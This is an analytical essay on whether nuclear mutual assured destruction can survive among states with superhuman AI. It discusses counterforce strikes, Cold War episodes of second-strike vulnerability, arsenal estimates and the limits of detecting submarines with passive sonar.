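# Whether nuclear mutual assured destruction survives among powers with superhuman AI

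## What mutual assured destruction requires

Mutual assured destruction exists when each of two states can inflict unacceptable damage on the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack, so neither can win by striking first. The United States and the Soviet Union reached this condition during the Cold War, and most analysts think it still holds between the United States and Russia. It depends on silo-based missiles, submarines, mobile launchers and the radio links that carry an order to fire. Researchers now ask whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let one state escape retaliation by finding, disabling or blocking enough of a rival's force.

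Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action, either by making the likely penalty outweigh the gain or by making success look too doubtful. A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the victim's retaliation. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear forces and command systems rather than its cities. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack meant to destroy or disable nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. The rival's second-strike force is whatever would survive such an attack and could still retaliate, including the means of giving the order.

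"Unacceptable damage" has no agreed measure. In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the threshold a political matter that depends on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology, and is very hard to define in advance. The dominant academic view is that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, they would devastate the United States, so destroying the rest would achieve little. American governments have long planned instead for damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty and that reducing the harm is worth the effort. The disagreement matters for AI because a leader who thinks in terms of damage limitation could be tempted by a technology that fell well short of enabling a perfect disarming strike.

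On either view, mutual assured destruction depends on how many weapons would survive an attack and still reach their targets, and the size of the whole arsenal is a poor guide to that number. China has nearly three times as many warheads as Britain. Yet Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimate that only about 34 Chinese warheads were with operational forces in January 2026. The one British submarine at sea at any given time carries about 40. Britain may therefore have more warheads ready to retaliate after a surprise attack on an ordinary day. If tension rose for some weeks first, China could take its warheads out of storage and disperse them, and it would then have more ready than Britain.

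### How five states protect their forces

Nine states have nuclear weapons. At the start of 2026 they held about 12,187 warheads. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's January 2026 estimates for the five largest stockpiles.

| State | Stockpiled warheads | Deployed warheads | Missile submarines | Intercontinental missile launchers on land | Nuclear-capable aircraft (long-range bombers, except France) |
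|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 | 324, silo and mobile | 60 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 | 400, all in silos | 65 |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 6 | about 475, silo and mobile, not all loaded | 20 |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 | none | about 50 |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 4 | none | none |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) describes the estimate of the American stockpile as based on "real" numbers, because the United States has declassified its total several times. It describes several of the other estimates as highly uncertain. New START, the treaty that obliged the United States and Russia to exchange data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026.

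Each type of launcher has its own protection. Every rival knows where a silo is, but the silo is a hardened shaft, and destroying the missile inside takes a direct hit or close to it. Bombers are fragile on the ground and survive by taking off in time. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, survives by moving and hiding. A missile submarine (SSBN), a nuclear-powered boat that carries long-range ballistic missiles, survives because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar.

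The United States spreads its nuclear weapons across silos, submarines and bombers, known as the triad. Submarines carry the largest share, about 970 of some 1,670 deployed long-range warheads. Another 400 sit on Minuteman missiles, with one warhead per silo, so an attacker must use at least one accurate warhead to destroy each one. Roughly 300 more are at bomber bases. The country has no mobile launchers on land, which Winter-Levy attributed to the public's likely reaction to nuclear missiles on its roads.

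Russia relies more on land-based missiles. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that these carry about 892 of its deployed warheads and submarines about 704, with another 200 at bomber bases. The missiles in silos and on submarines can launch within minutes. About 40 of the silos hold an old heavy missile that can carry up to ten warheads, so each is a far more valuable target than an American silo. The land force also includes mobile launchers, and at least five of the mobile divisions have a laser that may be used to blind spy satellites. Ukrainian drones damaged several bombers in 2025, and the bomber fleet fell from about 67 aircraft to about 60.

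For decades China protected its arsenal by keeping warheads, missiles and launchers apart. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think nearly all the warheads remain in storage, and that President Xi Jinping's purge of military leaders makes it unlikely that warheads are routinely handed over to the armed forces. But China has built many more launchers, including three fields of silos for solid-fuelled missiles. The Pentagon says more than 100 of these silos now hold a missile. Kristensen and Korda count about 320 silos of this type and assign only 150 warheads to them. An attacker that couldn't tell which silos were armed would have to aim at all of them. China also has about 130 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, others for shorter-range missiles, and six submarines on near-continuous patrol.

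Britain relies entirely on four submarines and keeps at least one on patrol at all times. Maintenance delays have lengthened its patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 days in recent years. On most days, a surprise attack on the submarines' port would leave Britain with one boat. France assigns about 240 of its 290 warheads to four submarines, one of which is always in overhaul, and the remaining 50 to Rafale combat aircraft.

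### Three ways to defeat retaliation

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani gave three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker can destroy the weapons before the rival uses them, which means locating every submarine and mobile launcher as well as hitting every silo. It can stop the order to fire by disabling nuclear command and control. This consists of the sensors, people, procedures and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to give and carry out a nuclear order. Or the attacker can intercept the missiles the rival fires.

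In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists what an attacker must achieve at the same time. It must destroy silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and keep the victim from launching on warning, that is, firing before the incoming warheads land. Its leaders must also overcome their own reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. Pimpale adds that the better the attacker's missile defence, the less thorough its first strike has to be.

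That allowance is an instance of a general point, which is that partial successes multiply. Suppose a state has *N* weapons. An attack destroys a fraction *d* of them, a fraction *c* of the survivors never receives a valid order, and defences intercept a fraction *i* of those that fly. The number that arrive is

*N* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *i*).

The percentages in this example are invented but not absurd. If a state has 300 weapons, destroying 90 percent of them would by itself leave 30, cutting off half would leave 150, and intercepting 60 percent would leave 120. No state would call any one of those results a victory, but the three measures together would leave six weapons.

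The attacker could do better than the formula predicts, because its methods can reinforce one another. Winter-Levy pointed out that a cyber attack that only delayed the order to fire would give the attacker more time to hunt for launchers. Missile defences also work better against a few missiles than against many. Lalwani thought American interceptors would probably stop a single intercontinental missile but that their success rate would fall sharply against a barrage. A strike that left fewer missiles for retaliation would therefore raise *i* as well as *d*.

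But an average of six can mislead, because weapons survive in batches. An American missile submarine carries up to 20 missiles, typically with four or five warheads each, so missing one boat could leave 80 to 100 warheads. An attacker that expected six warheads to arrive might face none if it found every submarine, and dozens if it missed one. The fractions also depend on one another. If the attack on the communications failed, or began an hour early, the victim would be on alert with its launchers on the move, which would lower *d* too.

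### Survivability, stability and limits on coercion

People who say that deterrence will or will not "survive" AI can mean different things. The narrowest claim is that retaliation stays possible, which depends on hardware and procedures. Enough weapons must remain after the worst attack a rival could mount, and someone must still be able to order their use.

Stability depends on how states behave, so it can fail even when retaliation remains possible. States that fear for their nuclear forces protect them by building more warheads and decoys, having their mobile launchers drive faster, or delegating launch authority to lower ranks. Winter-Levy granted that such steps might well preserve the ability to retaliate, but said they would also feed an arms race and make accidents more likely. The design of some weapons also undermines stability. Kristensen and Korda note that a single missile with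 several warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, which puts leaders under pressure in a crisis to fire their silo-based missiles before they lose them. A country could feel that pressure even if its submarines were safe at sea and able to retaliate.

Winter-Levy, following the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, argues that nuclear weapons limit what a stronger state can demand, because a contest between nuclear powers depends less on who is stronger than on who cares more and will run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on matters Russian leaders consider vital. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but still cannot make it give up what it most wants to keep.

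These comparisons show that richer states cannot easily make others obey, but they are weaker evidence that nuclear weapons are the reason. North Korea defied the United States for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, with artillery in range of Seoul and an alliance with China. Russia is stronger evidence, because its nuclear arsenal is the main thing that sets it apart from other economies of its size.

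The protection also covers only vital interests. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake to make a nuclear threat believable. Russia's arsenal did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russian bombers either. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda assess as having nuclear missions, and both governments kept the fighting below the nuclear level. A state could therefore keep a fully secure second-strike force and still lose influence in one lesser dispute after another to a rival with better conventional arms.

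### Superhuman AI and the stakes

Superhuman AI here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at most cognitive work, including military research and development. Goldstein and Salib instead discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define, following the AI company OpenAI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Military research matters most for deterrence because it could produce better sensors, cheaper interceptors and new ways into a rival's networks. Forecasts of how soon AI might produce these advances vary widely.

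Goldstein and Salib argue that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else, as is often assumed, only if the losers could no longer retaliate. If they still could, the leading state might win proxy wars and push its rivals out of contested regions, but it could not safely invade those rivals. If the United States lost the race under these conditions, it would give up policing the globe but could still defend its own territory. If instead AI let the leader disable other arsenals, the leader could demand tribute or annex land, and states that saw this coming would take dangerous steps to prevent it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue much the same, but add that technical superiority did not achieve the United States' political aims in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

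Analysts disagree about whether AI will make a disarming strike easier or harder. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two positions. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hold that the prospect of a rival with superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, replies that AI may help deception more than detection, acting as a "fog of war machine" that leaves an attacker less sure of what it sees. AI could do both, exposing one kind of launcher while helping to hide another.

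## Cold War episodes in which retaliation seemed at risk

Five times between the early 1950s and the mid-1980s, one superpower had reason to fear that the other could destroy or paralyse its nuclear forces before they could be used. These episodes are the most direct evidence of how states behave when a second-strike force looks weak. The danger was real in some cases, but in others the frightened side had badly misjudged its rival.

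### Bombers on the ground

In the early 1950s the United States could deliver nuclear weapons only by aircraft, and its plans left the aircraft exposed. Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber arm, expected to keep about 1,600 medium bombers and reconnaissance aircraft at 30 domestic bases and fly them to some 70 overseas bases when war began. A few of the overseas bases were only 200 nautical miles from Soviet targets. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND, a research institute then working mainly for the Air Force, to study the choice of bases. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) concluded in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* that under such a plan most of the force would suffer serious damage before it took off.

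Operating entirely from the United States would have cost too much. A bomber that could reach Soviet targets from there without refuelling would have been huge and easy to shoot down, and refuelling only from tankers in flight would have used up the money for bombers. Wohlstetter and colleagues preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and have them land overseas only briefly, to refuel. The Air Force moved toward this plan and brought many of its bombers home.

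RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) examined an attack on bases in the United States by 148 Soviet bombers, a fifth of the estimated Soviet force, flying at about 1,000 feet along routes that avoided most American radar. The vital parts of Strategic Air Command and most of the bomb stockpiles were at only 35 sites, and the average warning was about 30 minutes. RAND expected 102 bombs to go off over their targets and destroy 95 percent of the aircraft. Four hours' warning would have let most of the aircraft escape, but at most 12 percent would have left ready for combat, and a second wave could have attacked the airfields where the rest had to land. RAND proposed about fifty remedies, including more radar to the south, faster take-off, spare airfields and shelters, which would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on the force and its defence.

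Albert Wohlstetter brought the argument to the public in an essay that *Foreign Affairs* printed in January 1959. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike second, while many commentators assumed that a few hydrogen bombs on each side made war unthinkable. He estimated that if a state kept ten bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters that only a direct hit could break, the chance of one surviving a huge missile attack would be about one in a million. He also doubted that a state could buy safety by spreading its aircraft over more bases. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and one Soviet missile costing $16 million might destroy it. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the Soviet Union would have spent about ten cents to cancel each dollar of American spending, a measure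 analysts call the cost-exchange ratio.

The Polaris submarine, which made its first patrol in November 1960, was the lasting solution. Wohlstetter granted that a hidden, moving launcher was well suited to surviving an attack, but warned that an enemy could jam its communications or destroy the centres that sent its orders. The Navy had begun Polaris in 1956 partly for reasons of its own, so RAND's warnings were only part of the reason for the solution. By September 1961, ten years after the first study, the United States had or would soon have 80 Polaris missiles, and about a third of its nuclear strike force could leave on an hour's warning.

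The American bombers were certainly vulnerable, but it is much more doubtful that the Soviet Union could have carried out the attacks RAND assumed. About two-thirds of the aircraft in RAND's hypothetical 1956 attack were an old type that could not fly home, so their crews would have had to land in Mexico or meet submarines at sea. For 1960 and 1961, RAND tested attacks by 300 long-range Bear bombers and by 250 intercontinental missiles. In those years, a White House study put the number of Soviet Bears at about 40, and intelligence analysts could find no more than 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles.

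### The missile gap and the small Soviet force of 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental missile, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, soon boasted of mass production. American analysts had almost no way to check. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reports that in 1960 Air Force intelligence expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* says the highest projection would have given Soviet planners high assurance of severely damaging most American bomber bases in one salvo. The United States responded by starting or speeding up about a dozen weapons programmes at once.

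Satellite photography showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. The first fully successful reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing. In June 1961 the official US estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. The September revision, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), since published by the Office of the Historian, lowered it to 10 to 25. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was so cumbersome that it was deployed at only one operational site. The United States was ahead, partly because it had rushed to close a gap that did not exist.

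During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union was the side whose retaliation was at risk. The American war plan called for a single enormous attack. Its planners expected the full force to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, and they assumed that some Soviet weapons would reach the United States whatever happened. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, thought such an attack was an absurd response to a lost battle on the German border. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), he sketched a much smaller surprise attack on the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States.

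Kaysen counted 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases from which bombers could go on to the United States, and 16 points at missile sites. Strikes on the staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 aim points for the first wave. Of these, 21 lay close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. Kaysen assumed that a quarter would drop out on the way, so 55 would have to set off. They would fan out, fly in low to avoid radar and drop all their first bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen thought Soviet deaths from the initial raid might be under a million and probably not much more than 500,000.

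Kaysen acknowledged that there might be more missile sites than anyone knew, some bombers might be in the air or at other bases, and submarines might be at sea. He warned that even a few megatons falling on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, largely because so many lived in New York and Chicago. He credited each Soviet intercontinental missile with a 7-megaton warhead, so one or two surviving missiles could have caused most of those deaths. The Soviet Union also had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe, and the first wave would not have struck them.

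Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, describes what happened after President Kennedy asked the military whether a limited first strike was feasible. At a meeting on 20 September, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, said he doubted the new, low count of Soviet missiles and wanted the U-2 flights resumed. He advised that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key targets. Kennedy didn't comment on that advice. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended the existing plan, and Kennedy never received the limited option. Khrushchev dropped his Berlin deadline on 17 October, and four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, hinted in a speech that Washington knew the Soviet boasts about missiles were exaggerated.

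That October, Soviet leaders learned that the Americans also knew how few long-range missiles they had. Correcting this weakness took about two years. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 operational launchers, about 20 of them in hardened silos, according to a later estimate from the Office of the Historian. In 1962 Khrushchev also sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly as a quicker way to make up for his weak long-range force. If so, an attempt to fix the weakness led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

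### Following Soviet submarines

The Soviet Union put its first large class of modern missile submarines, which NATO called the Yankee, into service in 1967. Their missiles reached only about 2,400 kilometres, so the boats had to cross the Atlantic or the Pacific to threaten American cities. They were also noisy. To reach the Atlantic they had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States had laid lines of microphones on the seabed. The microphones picked up the hum of a submarine's machinery and gave a rough position. Patrol aircraft narrowed it down by dropping floating listening devices, and an attack submarine could then follow the Soviet boat from behind. In 1969 the American submarine *Lapon* trailed a Yankee for more than six weeks.

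How far this went is still partly secret. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, draw together the available evidence on American efforts to find submarines and mobile missiles. Besides the seabed arrays, they describe long listening cables towed by surface ships and the interception of Soviet naval radio traffic. They conclude that these efforts succeeded far more than scholars had recognised, and that second-strike forces have been much more vulnerable than most analysts admit. If they are right, Soviet submarines were not very safe for some years, even though most people regard the submarine as the safest place for a nuclear weapon.

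But much of Long and Green's evidence is indirect. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admires the research but notes how often words such as "likely", "suggestive" and "could have" appear at the critical points. Long and Green themselves warn against reading more into their claims than they make, but some recent writers on AI do. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, states that in the 1980s the Americans could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines. There is good public evidence that they could often follow individual boats, but it does not establish that they could have followed every boat at once, which a disarming first strike would require. The Soviet Union had also changed where its submarines went by the 1980s.

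Part of that change came from the missile carried by the Delta class, which entered service in the early 1970s. The missile could fly about 7,800 kilometres, far enough to reach the United States from Soviet coastal waters. The navy could now keep its missile submarines in bastions, which were defended areas near home in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Deltas could strike their targets without passing the American microphones. Designers had begun work on the missile in the mid-1960s, before the first Yankee went on patrol, so it can't have been a response to the trailing of Yankees.

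The Soviet Union also had a spy, John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who began selling it cipher material in the late 1960s and kept his ring going until 1985. Western officials believe the Soviet navy learned from his information how easily the Americans were hearing its submarines. The navy then fitted better machinery mounts and propellers, and by the mid-1980s its newest submarines were much harder to hear. Counting from the first Yankee patrols, it had taken about five years to move the patrol areas and more than fifteen to make the submarines quieter.

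The United States kept hunting Soviet submarines, and in 1986 its navy published a strategy of sending attack submarines into the bastions early in a conventional war, partly to sink the missile submarines there. Soviet leaders therefore had to assume that a war in Europe could shrink their nuclear force before anyone fired a nuclear weapon. Milne (2017) asks whether nuclear rivals really see mutual vulnerability as inescapable, and the American submarine programme suggests that the United States was not willing to treat it that way.

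### The window of vulnerability

In the 1970s American officials began to worry that a Soviet attack could destroy their missile silos. Their main concern was the SS-18, a missile that carried ten warheads. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned in a budget report for 1981, quoted in *Insuring Survivability* (1980), that the Soviet Union would soon be able to threaten most American silos with a relatively small part of its missile force. Aiming two warheads at each of the about 1,050 American silos would have taken about 2,100 warheads, which 210 of the 308 SS-18s could carry.

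Accuracy was the other half of the problem. The chance that a warhead destroys its target is roughly

*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*CEP*)²),

where *R* is the distance out to which the explosion would wreck the target and *CEP*, circular error probable, is the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. RAND's imagined missile of 1961 would wreck parked bombers out to 4.5 nautical miles and had a *CEP* of 5, so the formula gives 43 percent, close to RAND's own figure of about 40. A silo is far tougher. Scientific American (1983) reported that Minuteman silos could withstand blast pressures of up to about 2,000 pounds per square inch. A half-megaton explosion produces that pressure out to only about 300 metres. With a *CEP* of 1,000 metres, a warhead would have a 6 percent chance of destroying the silo. With one of 250 metres the chance is 63 percent, or 86 percent for two warheads if their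 errors are independent. Accuracy that improved fourfold would thus turn silos from nearly safe into probable losses.

The Carter administration's remedy was the MX, an accurate missile with ten warheads, and a way to hide it. Trucks would shuttle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. An attacker would then need at least 4,600 warheads instead of 2,100, because it would have to target every shelter. The Congressional Budget Office (1979) studied the budgetary effects if the Soviet Union responded by adding warheads, since the United States might then have to keep adding shelters. People in both states objected, and President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981. His administration next suggested placing 100 missiles so close together that the first explosions would destroy the warheads arriving behind them, but Congress refused to fund this in 1982.

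Reagan then appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, which reported in April 1983. Schlafly, in *Reagan Is Still in Charge*, quotes its judgement that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the American silos with a fraction of its missiles. But the commission argued that the silos should be considered together with the bombers and submarines. Soviet missiles from submarines near the American coast could hit bomber bases within minutes, while missiles from Soviet silos needed about half an hour. If both were launched together, the bomber bases would be hit well before the silos, and the president could fire the silo-based missiles in the interval. If the Soviet Union delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed at once, radar would give the bombers time to take off. Neither attack would hit the American submarines at sea.

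The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos and developing a small mobile missile. The government had once planned 200 missiles in survivable basing, but ended with a programme for 50 in silos that remained vulnerable (Zwart 2012). The first of these went on alert in 1986. The small mobile missile never entered service. After more than a decade of argument, the United States had decided to accept the weakness rather than repair it.

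In a 2008 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Pavel Podvig used Soviet documents to show that American analysts had substantially overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. He concluded that the Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike and that Soviet planners had concentrated on being able to retaliate. Even at the time, such calculations carried large margins of error. Leitenberg (2026) surveys more than forty models of a nuclear exchange between the two countries and notes that the same technical and tactical constraints weakened both sides' ability to attack.

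A recent essay on AI by Pimpale raises the reverse danger. It describes a secret government study of 1983 which indicated that, on generous assumptions, the MX might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The essay doesn't name the study, and no primary or scholarly source has confirmed the claim, so it is best treated as unverified until a document appears. The number of warheads also makes the claim doubtful as stated. The 100 missiles that the Scowcroft Commission recommended would have carried 1,000 warheads, fewer than one per silo, and the 50 deployed carried 500. Even the 200 originally planned would have allowed only 1.4 warheads per silo. Adding three warheads from each of 500 Minuteman IIIs to those on 100 MXs makes 2,500, still short of the 2,796 needed to aim two at every silo. In a passage Schlafly quotes, the commission said that the American missiles then deployed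 could not inflict similar damage on the Soviet silos, even if the United States fired them all. A secret study may have assumed a larger force or counted submarine missiles as well.

### Soviet fear of decapitation

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders worried more about a strike on themselves than about one on their silos. NATO had announced in December 1979 that it would station 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany unless negotiations made them unnecessary. The missiles were accurate and could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in under ten minutes. Each carried one warhead, so together they could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's more than one thousand silos. But they might have carried out a decapitation strike, killing the people who could give the order to fire or cutting their communications. The United States said the missile could not reach Moscow, but Soviet officers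 suspected that it could, or that a small change would make it do so. A directive that President Carter signed in 1980, and that soon leaked, had also given greater weight to Soviet leaders and command posts as targets.

In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Officers in London had to report such things as the number of lit windows in government buildings at night. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, passed on what he saw of the search. In November 1983, a few days before the first Pershing IIs arrived, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet forces put some nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

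Historians still disagree about how frightened Moscow was. A 1990 review by the president's intelligence advisers, declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles has argued that Soviet leaders never really expected an attack during Able Archer. Intelligence officers told to find warning signs will find some, so their reports may reflect their instructions more than their superiors' beliefs. No evidence has emerged that the United States intended to strike, so the fear was mistaken about intentions, but it was reasonable to worry about having too little time to respond. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order retaliation, longer than a Pershing II would have taken to arrive.

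The Soviet Union worked on several remedies for the threat from the Pershing II at once. In 1985 it put into service the SS-25, a new road-mobile intercontinental missile, and Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order if the leaders were dead. A 1987 treaty removed the threat itself by abolishing the Pershing II. Moscow had known about the missile for four years before its deployment and faced it for another four before the treaty.

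### Why nobody struck

Nobody attacked during any of these five windows, but five cases are too few to show that such windows are not very dangerous. If every window carried the same independent probability *p* of a first strike, the chance of getting through all five would be (1 − *p*)⁵, which remains above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 45 percent. By the usual statistical standard, the count alone therefore cannot rule out a 40 percent risk each time. Five is also an overcount. The missile gap that Americans feared did not exist, and the window of vulnerability rested mostly on an error about Soviet accuracy. One side came fairly close to a disarming capability perhaps twice, in 1961 and at some point in the submarine contest, and both times that side was the United States. With two cases, the same calculation rules out only risks above 78 percent.

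Nobody thinks the risk was nearly that high, but that judgment rests on who the leaders were and what they could see, and some of the reasons for it might not hold for an attacker with much better information. In September 1961 American intelligence had good coverage of just over half the areas where Soviet intercontinental missiles were most likely to be. It had found five confirmed or possible missile complexes, two of which analysts had not previously suspected. The Air Force disputed the low count and argued that there were about 50 launchers. Analysts could not have confidently told the president that the list was complete. Satellites and software that made such confidence possible would remove one reason not to attack.

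Even with better information, leaders would have other reasons not to strike first. Kennedy was more interested in avoiding nuclear war than in finding an effective way to start one, and a perfect list of intercontinental missiles would not have protected Europe. Better information would matter most to a leader who already believed that war was coming and wanted to know the odds. Such leaders do not always need good odds to attack. RAND noted in 1956 that American officers in November 1941 had thought an attack too hazardous for Japan to risk. The Japanese had spent months debating whether their chances at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most believed the odds were 40 to 60, but Japan attacked anyway.

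People also take comfort from these episodes because the vulnerable side had time to fix its weaknesses. It usually had years, because the threats developed slowly and often in public. Wohlstetter wrote about the threat from Soviet missiles before the Soviet Union had many, and NATO announced the Pershing II long before it could deploy one. Submarine tracking was an exception because the Americans kept their success secret, and the Soviet Union learned its extent partly from a spy.

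The events of 1961 are even less reassuring. As satellite photographs came in, the official American estimate of Soviet launchers fell from 50–100 to 10–25 in about three months. The Soviet Union then needed two years to build a force of about a hundred, and for most of that time the United States knew how weak it was. The Soviet Union was safe partly because the Americans could not use that knowledge to prepare a workable attack much faster than it could build missiles. Kaysen wrote that the raid he proposed would need careful operational studies and exercises to determine whether it would work, and when the Pentagon finished its next war plan, every option in it was again a massive attack.

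## Detecting submerged missile submarines

The Americans could follow Soviet submarines because they were noisy, but that advantage shrank as the submarines became quieter. To regain it, a navy with better AI would have to detect fainter sounds or some other trace of a submerged submarine. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge et al., 2020) put the chance that the oceans become transparent by the 2050s at 80 percent. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined the technologies in this debate and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and that the gains would be incremental.

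### Why the sea hides submarines

Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. Radar penetrates only a few centimetres below the surface. Only very low radio frequencies, which carry little information, reach even a few tens of metres down. Blue-green light goes further, but it loses about 5 percent of its strength per metre in fairly clear ocean water. Sound travels much better, and low-frequency sound can cross an ocean basin.

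Sound rarely travels in a straight line underwater. Its speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and saltiness, and it bends towards water in which it moves more slowly. This leaves shadow zones that little sound enters, where a submarine can hide. In shallow seas, sound also scatters off the surface and loses energy each time it strikes the bottom.

Modern missile submarines make little noise. Builders mount the machinery to keep its vibration from reaching the hull and shape the propellers to run quietly. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, thinks the ranges at which submarines can hear one another are shrinking despite better sonar.

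### The passive sonar equation

Passive sonar listens for a submarine's noise and sends out nothing, so it does not reveal the listener. Whether it detects a submarine depends on a sum:

*SE* = *SL* − *TL* − *NL* + *AG* − *DT*

The margin for detection equals the submarine's loudness, minus the sound lost on the way to the microphones, minus the background noise, plus the gain from combining the microphones' signals, minus the signal-to-noise ratio the detector needs. Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding 3 doubles the power and adding 10 multiplies it by ten.

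- *SE*, signal excess, is the margin. Above zero, the sonar will probably detect the submarine.
- *SL*, source level, is the sound the submarine gives off, expressed as if someone measured it one metre away.
- *TL*, transmission loss, is the weakening of the sound between the submarine and the microphones.
- *NL*, noise level, is the sound of ships, wind, waves and animals in the same band of frequencies.
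- *AG*, array gain, is the benefit of a long line of microphones, which can favour one direction and reject noise from the others.
- *DT*, detection threshold, is the ratio of signal to noise that the detector needs in order to catch most real targets without too many false alarms.

Better software mainly lowers *DT*, and it can raise *AG* somewhat. In an example with invented round numbers, the source level is 115, the noise 70, the array gain 20 and the threshold 5. The sonar can then detect the sound until it has lost 60 decibels. If the sound spreads equally in all directions, the loss is 20 log₁₀ *r*, with *r* in metres, and reaches 60 decibels at one kilometre. In shallower water the surface and the seabed confine the sound. If it spreads only sideways beyond the first kilometre, the loss grows half as fast from there.

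| Extra gain | Range if sound spreads in all directions | Range if it spreads only sideways after 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 km | 1 km |
| 3 decibels | 1.4 km | 2 km |
| 6 decibels | 2 km | 4 km |
| 10 decibels | 3.2 km | 10 km |
| 20 decibels | 10 km | 100 km |

The right-hand column is a best case because it leaves out absorption and energy lost to the seabed. Even so, a few decibels matter a good deal, because doubling the range of a fixed listening post quadruples the area it covers.

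Variation in the ocean's noise and sound transmission can easily exceed such gains. Stefanick reports that background noise in the deep central South China Sea can differ a hundredfold, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. Off Hainan, the island where China bases missile submarines, a small change of direction can alter transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, noise has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping has grown, which would cancel a 6-decibel improvement in about six years.

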